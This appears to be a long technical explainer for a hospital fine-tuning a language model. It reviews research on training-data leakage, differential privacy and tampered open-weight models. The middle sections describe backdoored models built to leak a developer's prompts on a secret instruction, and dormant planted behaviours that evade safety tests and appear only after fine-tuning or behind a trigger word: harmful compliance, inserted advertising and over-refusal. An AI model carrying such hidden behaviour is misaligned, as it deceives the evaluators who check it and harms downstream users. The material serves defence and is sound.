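The fine-tuned model's loss alone identifies the wrong record as training data, because any model has a low loss on a routine question. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the weakness of methods that rely on a model's confidence. Comparing the loss before and after fine-tuning correctly identifies the training record. This comparison requires the original model, which anyone can download if its weights are open.

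Ilić and colleagues used a more refined version of this comparison on models fine-tuned on news articles. They tested 10,000 passages from the training data and 10,000 unseen passages, and set the threshold so that they wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen ones. The table shows the percentage of the training passages they detected.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6 | 1.5 |
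| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0 | 17.6 |

LoRA made detection much harder, but the effect was smaller in larger models. It also depended on the data. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned with LoRA on a different news collection, the same method detected 46.7% of the passages it was trained on. All the main LoRA runs used rank 16, so the results don't cover other ranks.

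One epoch of fine-tuning is enough to create the risk. In a smaller test on a fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, Ilić and colleagues detected 54.1% of the texts used for fine-tuning after the first epoch and 90.2% after the third.

A 1% error rate matters more when few of the records an attacker checks were in the training data. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 patient records, of which the hospital trained on 3,600. At the 17.6% detection rate, the attacker correctly flags about 634 records and wrongly flags 964 of the other 96,400, so most of the flags are wrong. At the 99.0% rate, the attacker correctly flags 3,564 records and wrongly flags the same 964, so nearly four in five flags are correct.

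### How much text comes out

Researchers usually test for extraction by giving the model the beginning of a training record and checking whether it continues with the real text. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for one epoch on a million short passages. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each passage and counted the passage as memorised if the next 50 matched exactly. They excluded passages the model could already complete before fine-tuning. The memorised share was 0.015% for general web text, 4.1% for chatbot conversations and 4.6% for company emails. Much of the memorised email and conversation text was duplicated or followed a template.

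In a family of Qwen models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models memorised more passages. The number memorised grew as the parameter count raised to a power between 0.39 and 0.83, depending on the data, so a model ten times as large would memorise about 2.5 to 7 times as many.

A fine-tuned model may have stored some of its training data even if it never reproduces an answer exactly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on everyday instructions and then gave it 10,000 queries. None of its answers exactly matched the recorded ones, but when the researchers supplied the correct answer up to each token, the model's top guess for the next token was right 83% of the time. Exact matches are harder to get because a single different word near the start can change the rest of the answer.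 The 83% overstates memorisation, though, because a model that had never seen these answers would also predict many of their words.

The researchers also tested what someone could recover knowing only half of a question. For models trained on 3,000 programming or mathematics examples, they scored the overlap between recovered and recorded answers from 0 to 1. Knowing half of the question's sentences instead of all of them lowered the score from 0.676 to 0.624 for programming and from 0.445 to 0.303 for mathematics. Recovering questions from answers was harder. Simply asking the programming model the full question scored 0.651, so some of the overlap is probably because good answers to the same question tend to be similar.

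In a study closer to the hospital's situation, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models to make diagnoses from 10,000 real inpatient records that still contained patients' details. In 10,000 outputs, one model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. Some of the names may belong to staff, since the published example is a doctor's signature on a report.

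When the researchers gave the fine-tuned model 500 tokens of input, 28.2% of its outputs matched the training data for 30 tokens in a row. Before fine-tuning, 7.2% did, so some of the matching text was predictable without training on these patients. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports one test in which the recovery rate for personal details was 10.0% before fine-tuning and 11.3% afterwards. A hospital that tests its fine-tuned model therefore needs to run the same test on the original model to see how much fine-tuning added.

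Stopping at the epoch with the lowest held-out loss helps avoid overfitting but does not prevent memorisation. In the second model that Li, Qian and colleagues trained, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth epoch, while held-out loss and diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. The hospital's two epochs are still safer than seven.

### Repeated details and LoRA

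A patient who stays in hospital for months may appear in dozens of questions. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested the effect of such repetition by placing 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data between 1 and 50 times each. They trained four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters for three epochs with LoRA, then prompted them with the text that came just before each detail. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B reproduced at least half of the details that appeared 10 times. Gemma-3-1B reached that level at 50 copies, and VaultGemma-1B never did. The training data also included a task in which the models listed the personal details in a text, which may have made them more likely to produce such details.

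These results seem to contradict *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025), which found that LoRA models reproduced almost none of their training data, even with 20 copies of every example. After full fine-tuning on the same data, more than half of a small model's outputs paraphrased training text. But Wang and Li had the models write freely from a start marker, while Noor and colleagues supplied the words right before the secret. So a LoRA model may rarely produce private records unprompted but still complete one for someone who knows how it begins. Wang and Li also applied LoRA only to the attention layers, while Noor and colleagues applied it to the feed-forward layers too.

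Other work also suggests that LoRA reduces memorisation without preventing it. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorisation after 20 epochs of LoRA. In *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Savine (2025) trained Llama 2 on reports of drug side effects and found that memorisation increased with LoRA rank but then levelled off.

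### Details in the question and details in the answer

Masking excludes the ward's questions from the loss. In tests reported in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), masking made near-verbatim recovery of training questions less common for every model and dataset tested. It does not protect a detail that also appears in the answer. The risk of recovering that detail depends on whether the model can copy it from the question.

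In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether private training data could be recovered from a fine-tuned model. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to classify banking customers' messages, with the prompts masked from the loss. They added 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. In one version of the data, the prompt also showed the code, and in another it said "[redacted]" instead. After training, they hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them.

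When the code was visible in the prompt during training, the median rank of the correct code was below about 4,350th even after 64 appearances, which is close to guessing. The model had learned to copy the code from the prompt, so it repeated a different code when the researchers put one there. When they redacted the code from the prompt during training, the median rank was first after 16 appearances, because the model could lower its loss only by memorising the code.

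This result suggests that incomplete cleaning can increase memorisation. If the hospital's script removes a patient's name from the question but misses it in the pharmacist's answer, the model can no longer copy the name and has to memorise it. The hospital should check the answers at least as carefully as the questions.

Codes that appeared late in training were easier to recover when the learning rate was constant, but harder to recover when it fell over the run. How often a detail appears in the training data is therefore only a rough guide to its risk of being recovered.

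### Data from the provider's earlier training

Fine-tuning can also make personal data from the model's original training recoverable. *The Janus Interface* (2023) showed this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) warns against confusing this with memorisation of the fine-tuning data. This kind of recovery would affect the hospital's patients only if their details were already in the provider's training data.

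### Differentially private training

Differentially private training limits how much any one record can influence the finished model. The standard method, DP-SGD, changes each training step:

1. The program computes a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). If C is 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
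3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by the batch size. It then uses the result to update the weights.
4. It adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total, which it can convert into a single number, ε. More noise gives a smaller ε, and more steps give a larger one.

Clipping limits the influence of an unusual record, and the noise hides what remains. The guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. If M is the training procedure, then for any set O of possible results,

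Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Here δ is a small allowance, often 0.00001. *DP-SelFT* (2026) explains that using the finished model doesn't weaken the guarantee, however many questions people ask it.

At ε = 5, training on a patient's record can multiply the probability of any given output by at most e^5, or about 148. If a model trained without the record had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the patient's four-digit code, a model trained with it would have a chance of at most about 1.5%. This limit is useful protection for a secret that is hard to guess.

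The same guarantee is much weaker against membership inference. At ε = 5, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the records not used in training could still detect up to 99.3% of the training records. At ε = 1, the limit is 2.7%. These are worst-case limits, and real attacks may detect far fewer.

Noor and colleagues extracted none of the email addresses or phone numbers from any of the four models trained at ε = 5, even those that appeared 50 times. This is stronger protection than the guarantee provides, because the guarantee covers only one record at a time. For a detail in 50 records, the effective ε can be as high as 250, which is too high to guarantee anything useful. To protect patients, a hospital would have to apply the guarantee to all of a patient's records as one unit.

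Clipping without noise was less reliable. With it, recovering at least half of the details took 50 copies instead of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B, but only 20 instead of 10 in Gemma-2-2B.

Two models with the same ε can also memorise very different amounts, as Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirical Privacy Variance*. Choosing the training settings that perform best at a fixed ε often increased memorisation. A developer therefore needs to test for leaks even after private training.

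### What private training costs

The noise can easily be much larger than the gradient. For a LoRA adapter with 44 million parameters, with C and σ both set to 1, the average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. The noise has a length of about 104 with a batch of 64 examples, and about 1.6 with a batch of 4,096. Private training therefore needs large batches, although some of the noise cancels out over many steps.

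*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses batches of 4,096 examples at an ε of 8 or 16. The hospital's 3,600 training pairs would not fill one such batch. The paper's title also refers to another drawback of differential privacy, lower factual accuracy.

The loss of accuracy varies too much between studies for a single figure to be useful. Noor and colleagues found that it differed between their four models. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which privacy strong enough to protect personal details substantially reduced performance. Better methods can reduce this loss. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a program that learned to adjust the clipping and noise during training improved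 prediction of held-out text at every ε tested, from 0.5 to 8.

Differentially private training unavoidably limits how much a model can learn from any single record, whether the record contains a patient's secret or a useful fact. This limit applies even when only one record explains how to handle a rare drug interaction, which is another reason to use retrieval for such facts.

Less demanding methods without a formal guarantee may be enough for some developers. *TRAP* (2026) adds a penalty for memorisation to the training loss and reports less leakage in the worst cases with little loss of performance, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Borkar and colleagues predict before training which passages a model will memorise, so that the developer can remove them. For one model, the 1% of passages predicted to be most at risk included 95% of the memorised web text but only 7% of the memorised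 chatbot conversations, which are more like the hospital's data.

### Removing details and restricting access

Removing personal details before training is the most direct protection, because a model can't memorise a name that isn't in its data. It also doesn't require large batches. But removal software misses some details. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* reports that, in its tests, the software missed nearly half of the mentions of places. It also mislabelled medication quantities as dates of birth and removed them, which would be a serious error in pharmacists' answers.

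Some records are sensitive even without names. Li, Qian and colleagues read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the training records. They found 30 pieces of protected information that their detection software had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of substance use and family trauma. A rare illness and an unusual family history could identify a patient to someone who knows them.

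Restricting access leaves the memorised data in the model but reduces the number of people who can get at it. Keeping the weights private and hiding token probabilities blocks the membership test that Ilić and colleagues used, but 13 of the 14 services that Li, Wu and colleagues checked either provided the probabilities of generated tokens or planned to. Hiding the probabilities would not have stopped Noor and colleagues, who needed only the model's written answers. Filters that block personal details in answers protect only the interface they are attached to, so they do nothing if someone copies the weights.

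The hospital should first remove personal details and duplicates, then train briefly with LoRA and masked prompts, and let only staff who are already allowed to see such records use the model. If it wants to publish the weights or open the model to the public, it has a much stronger reason to use differentially private training, though it would probably need far more data for that to work well.

Before deployment, the hospital can test for leaks by training a separate copy of the model with a few invented patients added to the data, then checking whether that copy completes their details more often than those of invented patients who were not in its training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend running such tests with the secret visible in the prompt, with it hidden, and with another secret in its place, because a model that is only copying from the prompt can look as if it has memorised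 the secret.

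## What can happen if the downloaded model was tampered with?

Any harm described so far comes from the developer's own training on an untampered model. If someone altered the model before the developer downloaded it, the developer can unknowingly complete an attack by fine-tuning it.

Three parties are involved. The attacker is either the model's provider or someone who alters a provider's model and uploads the result. The developer fine-tunes the tampered model on private data, using its own settings and hardware. The third party is whoever is harmed, such as patients whose records are in the data or people who use the finished product. The attacker never sees the data or controls the training. Afterwards, the attacker may need a copy of the fine-tuned weights, only the ability to query the model, or no access at all.

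Modern file formats can stop a downloaded model from running malicious code on the developer's computer, but they don't protect against an attack in the weights themselves. Nobody can tell by inspecting billions of weights how the model will behave after more training.

### Storing training examples in the weights

The most literal kind of data theft uses the weights as a notebook. Take one unit in a network, with inputs x, weights w and output h. When the unit is active, the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is

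∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) × x

One training step on one example adds a multiple of a unit's input to that unit's weights. This normally reveals little, because thousands of examples change the same weights. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered models so that certain units record a single example and then stay inactive for the rest of training. Someone who later obtains the weights can read the example from them.

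The researchers tested this attack on a small image classifier and on BERT, an early language model that they fine-tuned to sort questions by type. They recovered dozens of training examples, including whole questions followed by a few stray words.

The method would be hard to use against the hospital. It recovered text only from the weights, and it assumed full fine-tuning of a classifier. LoRA freezes the original weights, so it would probably stop these units from recording anything, although Feng and Tramèr did not test this. The tampering also lowered accuracy, and a unit that failed to switch off could ruin the model, which a developer would notice.

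Their result on differential privacy applies more widely. They altered small image models to reveal whether one chosen example was in the training data, then trained them with differential privacy. The measured leak came close to the maximum that the guarantee allows, which at ε = 5 leaves little protection against membership inference. Developers often accept a guarantee this loose because attacks on untampered models usually reveal far less than the maximum, but they can't rely on that when the model comes from an untrusted source.

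### Making membership inference easier

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors* (a separate paper with the same main title), strengthened membership inference instead. Their attacker has a list of records and wants to know which ones the developer trained on. The attacker alters a language model so that its loss on all of these records is unusually low. Fine-tuning then keeps the loss low for the records in the developer's data and lets it rise again for the others, which makes the two groups easy to tell apart.

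The table shows the percentage of training records they detected while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

| Records | Honest model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names and contact details | 24.2 | 96.3 |
| Personal details from a public privacy dataset | 4.9 | 87.4 |
| Hospital records (MIMIC-IV) | 2.4 | 93.3 |

In the earlier example of 100,000 patient records, an attacker with a detection rate of 4.9% would correctly flag about 176 patients and wrongly flag 964. With a detection rate of 87.4%, the attacker would correctly flag about 3,146 and still wrongly flag 964.

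These rates probably overstate the danger to most developers, because the main experiments used a language model with only 125 million parameters and put each inserted record into the training data ten times. But the developer would have had little warning of the tampering. With the public privacy dataset, the tampered and untampered models had the same held-out loss before and after fine-tuning. With the hospital records, the tampered model started with a much lower loss than the untampered one (1.42 against 5.01), which a developer might well take as a reason to choose it.

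### Recovering private prompts by asking for them

The attack closest to the hospital's situation works without the weights or a list of suspected records. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tampered with four Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Acting as the developer, they then fine-tuned each model for five epochs on 5,000 examples from public datasets, which stood in for private data. They then tried to recover the training prompts through the interface any user would have.

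In the best practical case, the attack recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 prompts word for word. Under ideal conditions, where the attacker knows the first word of every prompt and how many prompts begin with it, the figure rose to 94.9% for the largest model.

The paper compares both numbers with an untampered model only in graphs, but it gives exact figures for a smaller test on Qwen2.5-7B. The tampered model leaked 39.6% of the prompts, while the untampered version leaked 9.1% in one comparison and 5.0% in another. Tampering therefore made the leak roughly four to eight times as large. Even the untampered model reproduced at least 250 prompts exactly.

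Zhang and colleagues trace the leak to training that includes the prompts in the loss. This training teaches a model to predict what users write, but a deployed chat model writes only the assistant's turn, so most of what it learned about prompts is normally inaccessible. The tampered model has been trained to respond to a secret instruction by generating likely user prompts. After the developer fine-tunes it, the same instruction makes it generate the developer's own prompts.

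The researchers checked this explanation by comparing the distribution of the fine-tuned model's responses to the instruction with the distribution it had learned for users' turns. For prompts starting with one common word, the KL divergence between the two was 0.61 without tampering and 0.11 with it.

Larger models leaked more, so models with more than 32 billion parameters may leak even more. But the attack takes many questions. The researchers guessed common first words and collected 2,000 answers for each, so 50 guesses required up to 100,000 answers. This recovered more than half of the prompts in many of their tests. A public service that limits requests might slow or detect such an attacker, and an outside attacker can't question a tool that only the hospital's pharmacists can reach.

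### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

Unlike data theft, a planted behaviour can do damage without any further contact from the attacker. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) made small models that behaved normally when downloaded but showed a planted behaviour once a developer fine-tuned them on harmless data.

This is possible because a safety test checks a model at one setting of its weights. Fine-tuning moves the weights to a nearby setting, and the developer's loss does not control how the model responds to unrelated prompts there. An attacker can therefore train a model to behave well at the original setting and badly at nearby ones.

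In the most serious version, the planted behaviour was complying with harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.2-3B complied with before and after 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on each of four harmless datasets.

| Training data | Honest model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | 11.0 | 55.5 |
| Programming instructions | 42.7 | 89.9 |
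| Mathematics | 24.2 | 94.7 |
| Medical research questions | 22.5 | 92.1 |

Before fine-tuning, the tampered model looked slightly safer than the honest one. Afterwards, a developer who noticed the weak refusals might not suspect an attack, since honest models lose refusals too. (The honest model's 24.2% after mathematics is itself higher than most of the results Cao and colleagues got with LoRA, perhaps because this was a smaller model and a longer run of full fine-tuning.)

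Other versions planted milder behaviours. One inserted a fast-food company's name into answers. In Phi-2, another small model, the name appeared in 65.3% of answers after training on mathematics and 47.2% after programming, but only 0.6% after Alpaca. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that training on Alpaca directly counteracts this behaviour, presumably because the dataset consists of everyday answers without advertising. Alpaca contains no refusals of harmful requests, so it did not suppress harmful compliance in the same way. A third version made models refuse reasonable questions. Its effect was clear mainly after training on mathematics, and models refused at most 25.2% of questions.

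The attack's success seems to depend heavily on the developer's choices, although the researchers describe it as robust to them. After a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was trained on medical questions with the standard settings, 43.6% of its answers contained the advertising. The figure was 8.8% with LoRA, and 4.8% when the researchers lowered the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00001. Lower success with some settings might not matter to an attacker, because a popular model only has to go wrong for some of the developers who download it. The tests covered only advertising, so they don't show that LoRA would have protected refusals.

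Fine-tuning can also trigger behaviour that an attacker designed to appear after a different change to the model. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, planted behaviours meant to appear when a developer compresses a model, removes some of its weights or merges it with another model. In a side experiment, they fully fine-tuned a tampered Llama-3.1-8B instead. The planted advertising appeared in 71% of answers after 100 steps on encyclopedia articles, and in 46% after 1,500 steps. Fine-tuning on programming instructions did not trigger it at all. A second planted behaviour, switching to Chinese when a prompt contained a secret phrase, reached 95% after fine-tuning on the articles. With the programming data, it stayed at or below 14% and eventually disappeared.

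Programming data activated advertising in one tampered model but not in another. Zhan and colleagues do not establish which kinds of data reliably activate such behaviour, so a developer cannot judge the risk from its own dataset.

Hospitals that fine-tune models on scans or tissue images face a related risk. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found that earlier attacks of this type on image models often failed, with success rates of 1–3%, when the developer trained the whole model on a different kind of image. Their own attack succeeded up to 97% of the time. In one test, the developer trained on tissue images from three hospitals and used the model at a fourth. Adding a hidden pattern to images of tumours changed the model's answer to "no tumour" in 71.8% of cases. This attack is much more targeted than the others, because the attacker has to know the developer's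 task well enough to collect similar images and must later get the pattern into the images the model checks.

### How seriously to take these attacks

The researchers tampered with all of these models themselves, so their results show that the attacks are possible but not that anyone is carrying them out. The models were also small by current standards. Gloaguen and colleagues tested nothing larger than 3 billion parameters because their method needs much more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning, and they don't know whether it works on larger models. The evidence is strongest for the prompt theft, which worked on all four models and worked better on the larger ones.

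Tampering sometimes lowers a model's accuracy enough to be noticed. The 3-billion-parameter Llama in the table above fell from 68.5% to 56.4% on school mathematics and from 56.7% to 42.7% on programming. A developer who compared its scores with those the provider published would have reason to be suspicious.

But other tampered models showed no noticeable loss of ability. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, the model with planted advertising averaged 69.3% on five general tests, against 68.5% for the original. Gloaguen and colleagues even made a tampered model that was better than its original at Galician, a language that most models handle poorly. Many developers look for a free model that beats the original in an unusual specialty like this. After training on medical questions, the tampered model put the advertisement into 92.3% of its answers.

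### Checking the source and masking the prompts

The easiest precaution is to check that the file came from the provider. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If the hash of the hospital's copy matches the one the provider published, nobody altered the model on the way. This check detects tampering by someone who re-uploaded the model, but not by the provider, whose published hash would match the tampered file. It also doesn't show that a compressed or specialised version from an unknown account is safe, even if the hospital trusts the company that made the original.

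Against prompt theft, the best defence is one the hospital should be using anyway. Zhang and colleagues measured partial recovery with a match ratio:

match ratio = 2p / (x + r)

Here x is the length of a real prompt, r is the length of the model's output, and p is the number of tokens at the start that are the same in both. If both are 20 tokens long and only the first ten match, the ratio is 50%. The table shows the average for Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset.

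| Model and training | Average match ratio (%) |
|---|---|
| Untampered, ordinary training | 13.4 |
| Tampered, ordinary training | 29.8 |
| Tampered, LoRA | 30.6 |
| Tampered, compressed to 8 bits per weight afterwards | 30.2 |
| Tampered, 1,000 safety examples added | 33.9 |
| Tampered, prompts masked | 5.2 |

Masking reduced the recovery of prompts from the tampered model to below the level for an untampered model trained without masking. The developer has to check that masking is on, because in TRL this depends on the data format. Even with masking, the loss still includes the answers. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover only prompts, so their result is not evidence that a patient's name in a pharmacist's answer would be safe from a tampered model.

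Most of the other defences the researchers tested failed. Training for more epochs strengthened the attack because the model memorised the prompts better. Differential privacy stopped it, cutting the match ratio from 50.9% to at most 1.3% in a Llama model, but accuracy on mathematics fell from 14.0% to 4.6% or less. Older methods for removing planted behaviour typically need a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the secret instruction, and the developer has neither. Hiding which model the product is based on would not help much either, because the researchers could plant a second hidden response that let them recognise their own model.

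They also tested whether a developer could expose the tampering by asking the fine-tuned model in plain language for its training prompts. This worked when the secret instruction was also in plain language, recovering 26.7% of the prompts, compared with 4.6% from an untampered model. When the secret instruction was a meaningless string, the same question recovered only 6.2%, while the attacker could still recover 35.9%.

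Dormant behaviour is easier to expose, at least in the versions tested. Gloaguen and colleagues found that compressing their tampered 1-billion-parameter model to 4 bits per weight raised the advertising from 0.3% to 91.8% of answers, without any fine-tuning. Compressing it to 8 bits had no effect. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised the rate to 99.1%. A developer can apply 4-bit compression or random noise to a copy of the downloaded model and run safety tests on it before training. An attacker who expected this check might be able to design an attack that avoids it, and no one has tried the check on a large model. For image models, Jin and colleagues found that six of seven existing defences were unreliable against their attack, and the seventh works only on one family of models.

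Testing the fine-tuned model is the surest way to find a planted behaviour, but it can miss one that appears only in response to a cue. In another version of the advertising attack, Gloaguen and colleagues made the behaviour depend on a particular word in the prompt. After the model was trained on programming data, the advertisement appeared in 68.1% of its answers when the word was present and 0.1% when it was absent. A hospital that didn't know the word would almost certainly approve that model, so it should give more weight to where the model came from than to a clean test result.

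## How can a developer keep refusals, and check that they were kept?

A developer can protect refusals through the training data, the training settings, the loss or the weights, or repair them after training. Each method has a drawback, which may be the need for extra data, worse results on the task, or over-refusal, where the model also refuses reasonable questions. Over-refusal is a failure for the hospital because ward staff need answers about fatal doses.

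Experiments on harmless data are the most useful guide for the hospital, because its own data contain no harmful examples. Many published comparisons, including those in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* and *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), instead test methods with harmful examples mixed into the training data, as an attacker might do.

### Adding refusals to the training data

The simplest protection is to mix harmful requests, paired with refusals, into the training data. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a public collection of safety examples. Adding these examples reduced harmful compliance from 16.0% to 4.8% after training on Dolly, and from 18.5% to 9.8% after training on Alpaca. Scores for general helpfulness barely changed.

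A stricter method, A-GEM, uses the refusal examples to correct each training step. The program computes one gradient, g, on the developer's examples and another, s, on the stored refusals. If their dot product is negative, the step would make the refusals less probable, so the program removes the conflicting part:

g′ = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

If g is (3, −2) and s is (0, 1), the dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The model still learns from the first component, and the second no longer pushes it away from refusing. With A-GEM, compliance after training on Dolly fell to 0.6%. But the model answered only 67.6% of tricky, harmless prompts, compared with 80.5% after ordinary training, and its helpfulness score fell from 4.46 to 3.81 out of 10.

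Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared A-GEM with five other methods designed to prevent forgetting, on three tasks and three model families. The best was Dark Experience Replay, which stores the logits z that the original model gave for each refusal example and penalises any change in them:

L = L_task + λ‖f(x) − z‖²

Here f(x) is the current model's logits and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The stored logits show how much higher the original model scored a refusal than each alternative, which the text of the refusal does not show.

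Alssum and colleagues assume that the company fine-tuning a model also made it safe and still has the safety data it used. A developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model usually lacks those data, and Farn, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* that public substitutes are typically of lower quality. The hospital can partly solve this by running the downloaded model on publicly available harmful requests and storing its refusals and logits.

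Using the model's own answers for the ordinary training examples may also help preserve refusals. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then trained it on those answers. It complied with harmful requests much less often than after training on the original answers, and one epoch on its own Dolly answers made it slightly safer than it was before fine-tuning. Having pharmacists choose among the downloaded model's answers, suggested earlier as a way to limit forgetting, might therefore protect refusals as well.

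### Removing risky examples

Instead of adding examples, the developer can remove the ones most likely to weaken refusals. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, give every training example a risk score in three steps:

1. They train one copy of the model to be safer and another on harmful answers. The differences between these copies and the original give a safety direction and a danger direction in the space of the weights.
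2. They compute how one training step on the example would change each weight matrix, and scale every change to the same length. Without this scaling, examples with short answers get misleadingly high scores.
3. They measure how far the change points in the danger direction, subtract how far it points in the safety direction, and add up the results over all the matrices.

To test the scores, they divided 5,000 examples into five groups of 1,000 by risk and trained a separate model on each. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that models complied with after training on groups from the Dolly dataset.

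| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The earlier rankings by He and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues did much worse here. With He and colleagues' gradient method, Qwen3-8B complied with 3.5% of harmful requests after training on the group ranked riskiest and 15.6% after training on the group ranked safest. But these methods were built to find a few extreme examples, so ranking a whole dataset is a harder test than they were meant for.

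The new scores also work across models, but only for ranking examples by risk. When Wang and colleagues scored examples with Qwen3-8B and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them, compliance fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest, but training on the safest group still produced 28.0% compliance. A developer should therefore compute the scores on the model it plans to train.

The main drawback is probably the loss of useful examples. The hospital's riskiest examples could well include the questions about overdoses that its staff most need answered, and the researchers do not report task accuracy for the five groups. Training a deliberately harmful copy is also awkward for a hospital. It would be easier to score the examples with an existing reward model, which is trained to rate answers. The average gap in compliance between the riskiest and safest groups was 43.8 points with a reward model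 and 49.9 with the new method, though the reward model was much less reliable for the groups in between.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* that scoring examples one at a time ignores the overall distribution of the training data. Their method compares that distribution with safe and harmful reference data.

### Gentler training settings

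Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage that researchers blame on fine-tuning itself. They varied the batch size, the learning rate and the number of batches averaged before each update, and added epochs when gentler settings slowed learning. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on the Dolly dataset, the best settings cut the share of harmful requests it complied with from 16.0% to 4.6% and raised its helpfulness score from 4.46 to 4.89.

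Their explanation is that the model keeps its refusals only while its weights stay fairly close to the downloaded ones, and that large, noisy training steps move them too far. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared at a noise level that reduced general helpfulness only slightly.

They also propose averaging the weights over the course of training:

average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

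This lowered compliance further, to 2.7%. The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with, then the percentage of harmless but tricky prompts it answered. All the models were trained on Dolly.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.0, 80.5 | 63.5, 88.6 | 49.0, 82.9 |
| Best settings | 4.6, 74.8 | 13.3, 80.0 | 18.3, 77.6 |
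| A-GEM | 0.6, 67.6 | 2.5, 78.6 | 4.6, 76.7 |
| Weight averaging | 2.5, 80.0 | 3.1, 87.6 | 1.5, 78.6 |

Weight averaging looks best in this table, but the published formula does not explain why. Kim and colleagues give η as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another. Even at 0.25, the downloaded weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten steps, so the average covers little more than the last few steps of training. Such an average could hardly hold the model near its starting point, yet the researchers explain the benefit that way. Their code may differ from the formula, so a developer who implemented the formula might not get the same result.

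Later results only partly support the broader claim about settings. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on the task, as a careful developer would. Their 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe after fine-tuning as before, but this was an easy test, because tasks such as school mathematics rarely weaken refusals.

In a harder test, Fraser and colleagues trained on Dolly and Alpaca using LoRA, with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00002, which is very low for LoRA. Harmful compliance still rose substantially in both of their open-weight models, including Llama-3.2-1B, which Kim and colleagues also used. Gentle training settings therefore reduce the risk but do not remove it.

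The choice of data can matter more than the settings. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a set of instructions with detailed explanations, and measured a 0% rate of compliance with harmful requests. With 50,000 examples, the rate was 0.19%. But most of their results rely on keyword matching, which can miscount refusals in fine-tuned models.

### A penalty for moving away from the downloaded model

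The developer can also add a term to the loss that grows as the model's predictions move away from the downloaded model's:

L = L_task + β × KL(p₀‖p)

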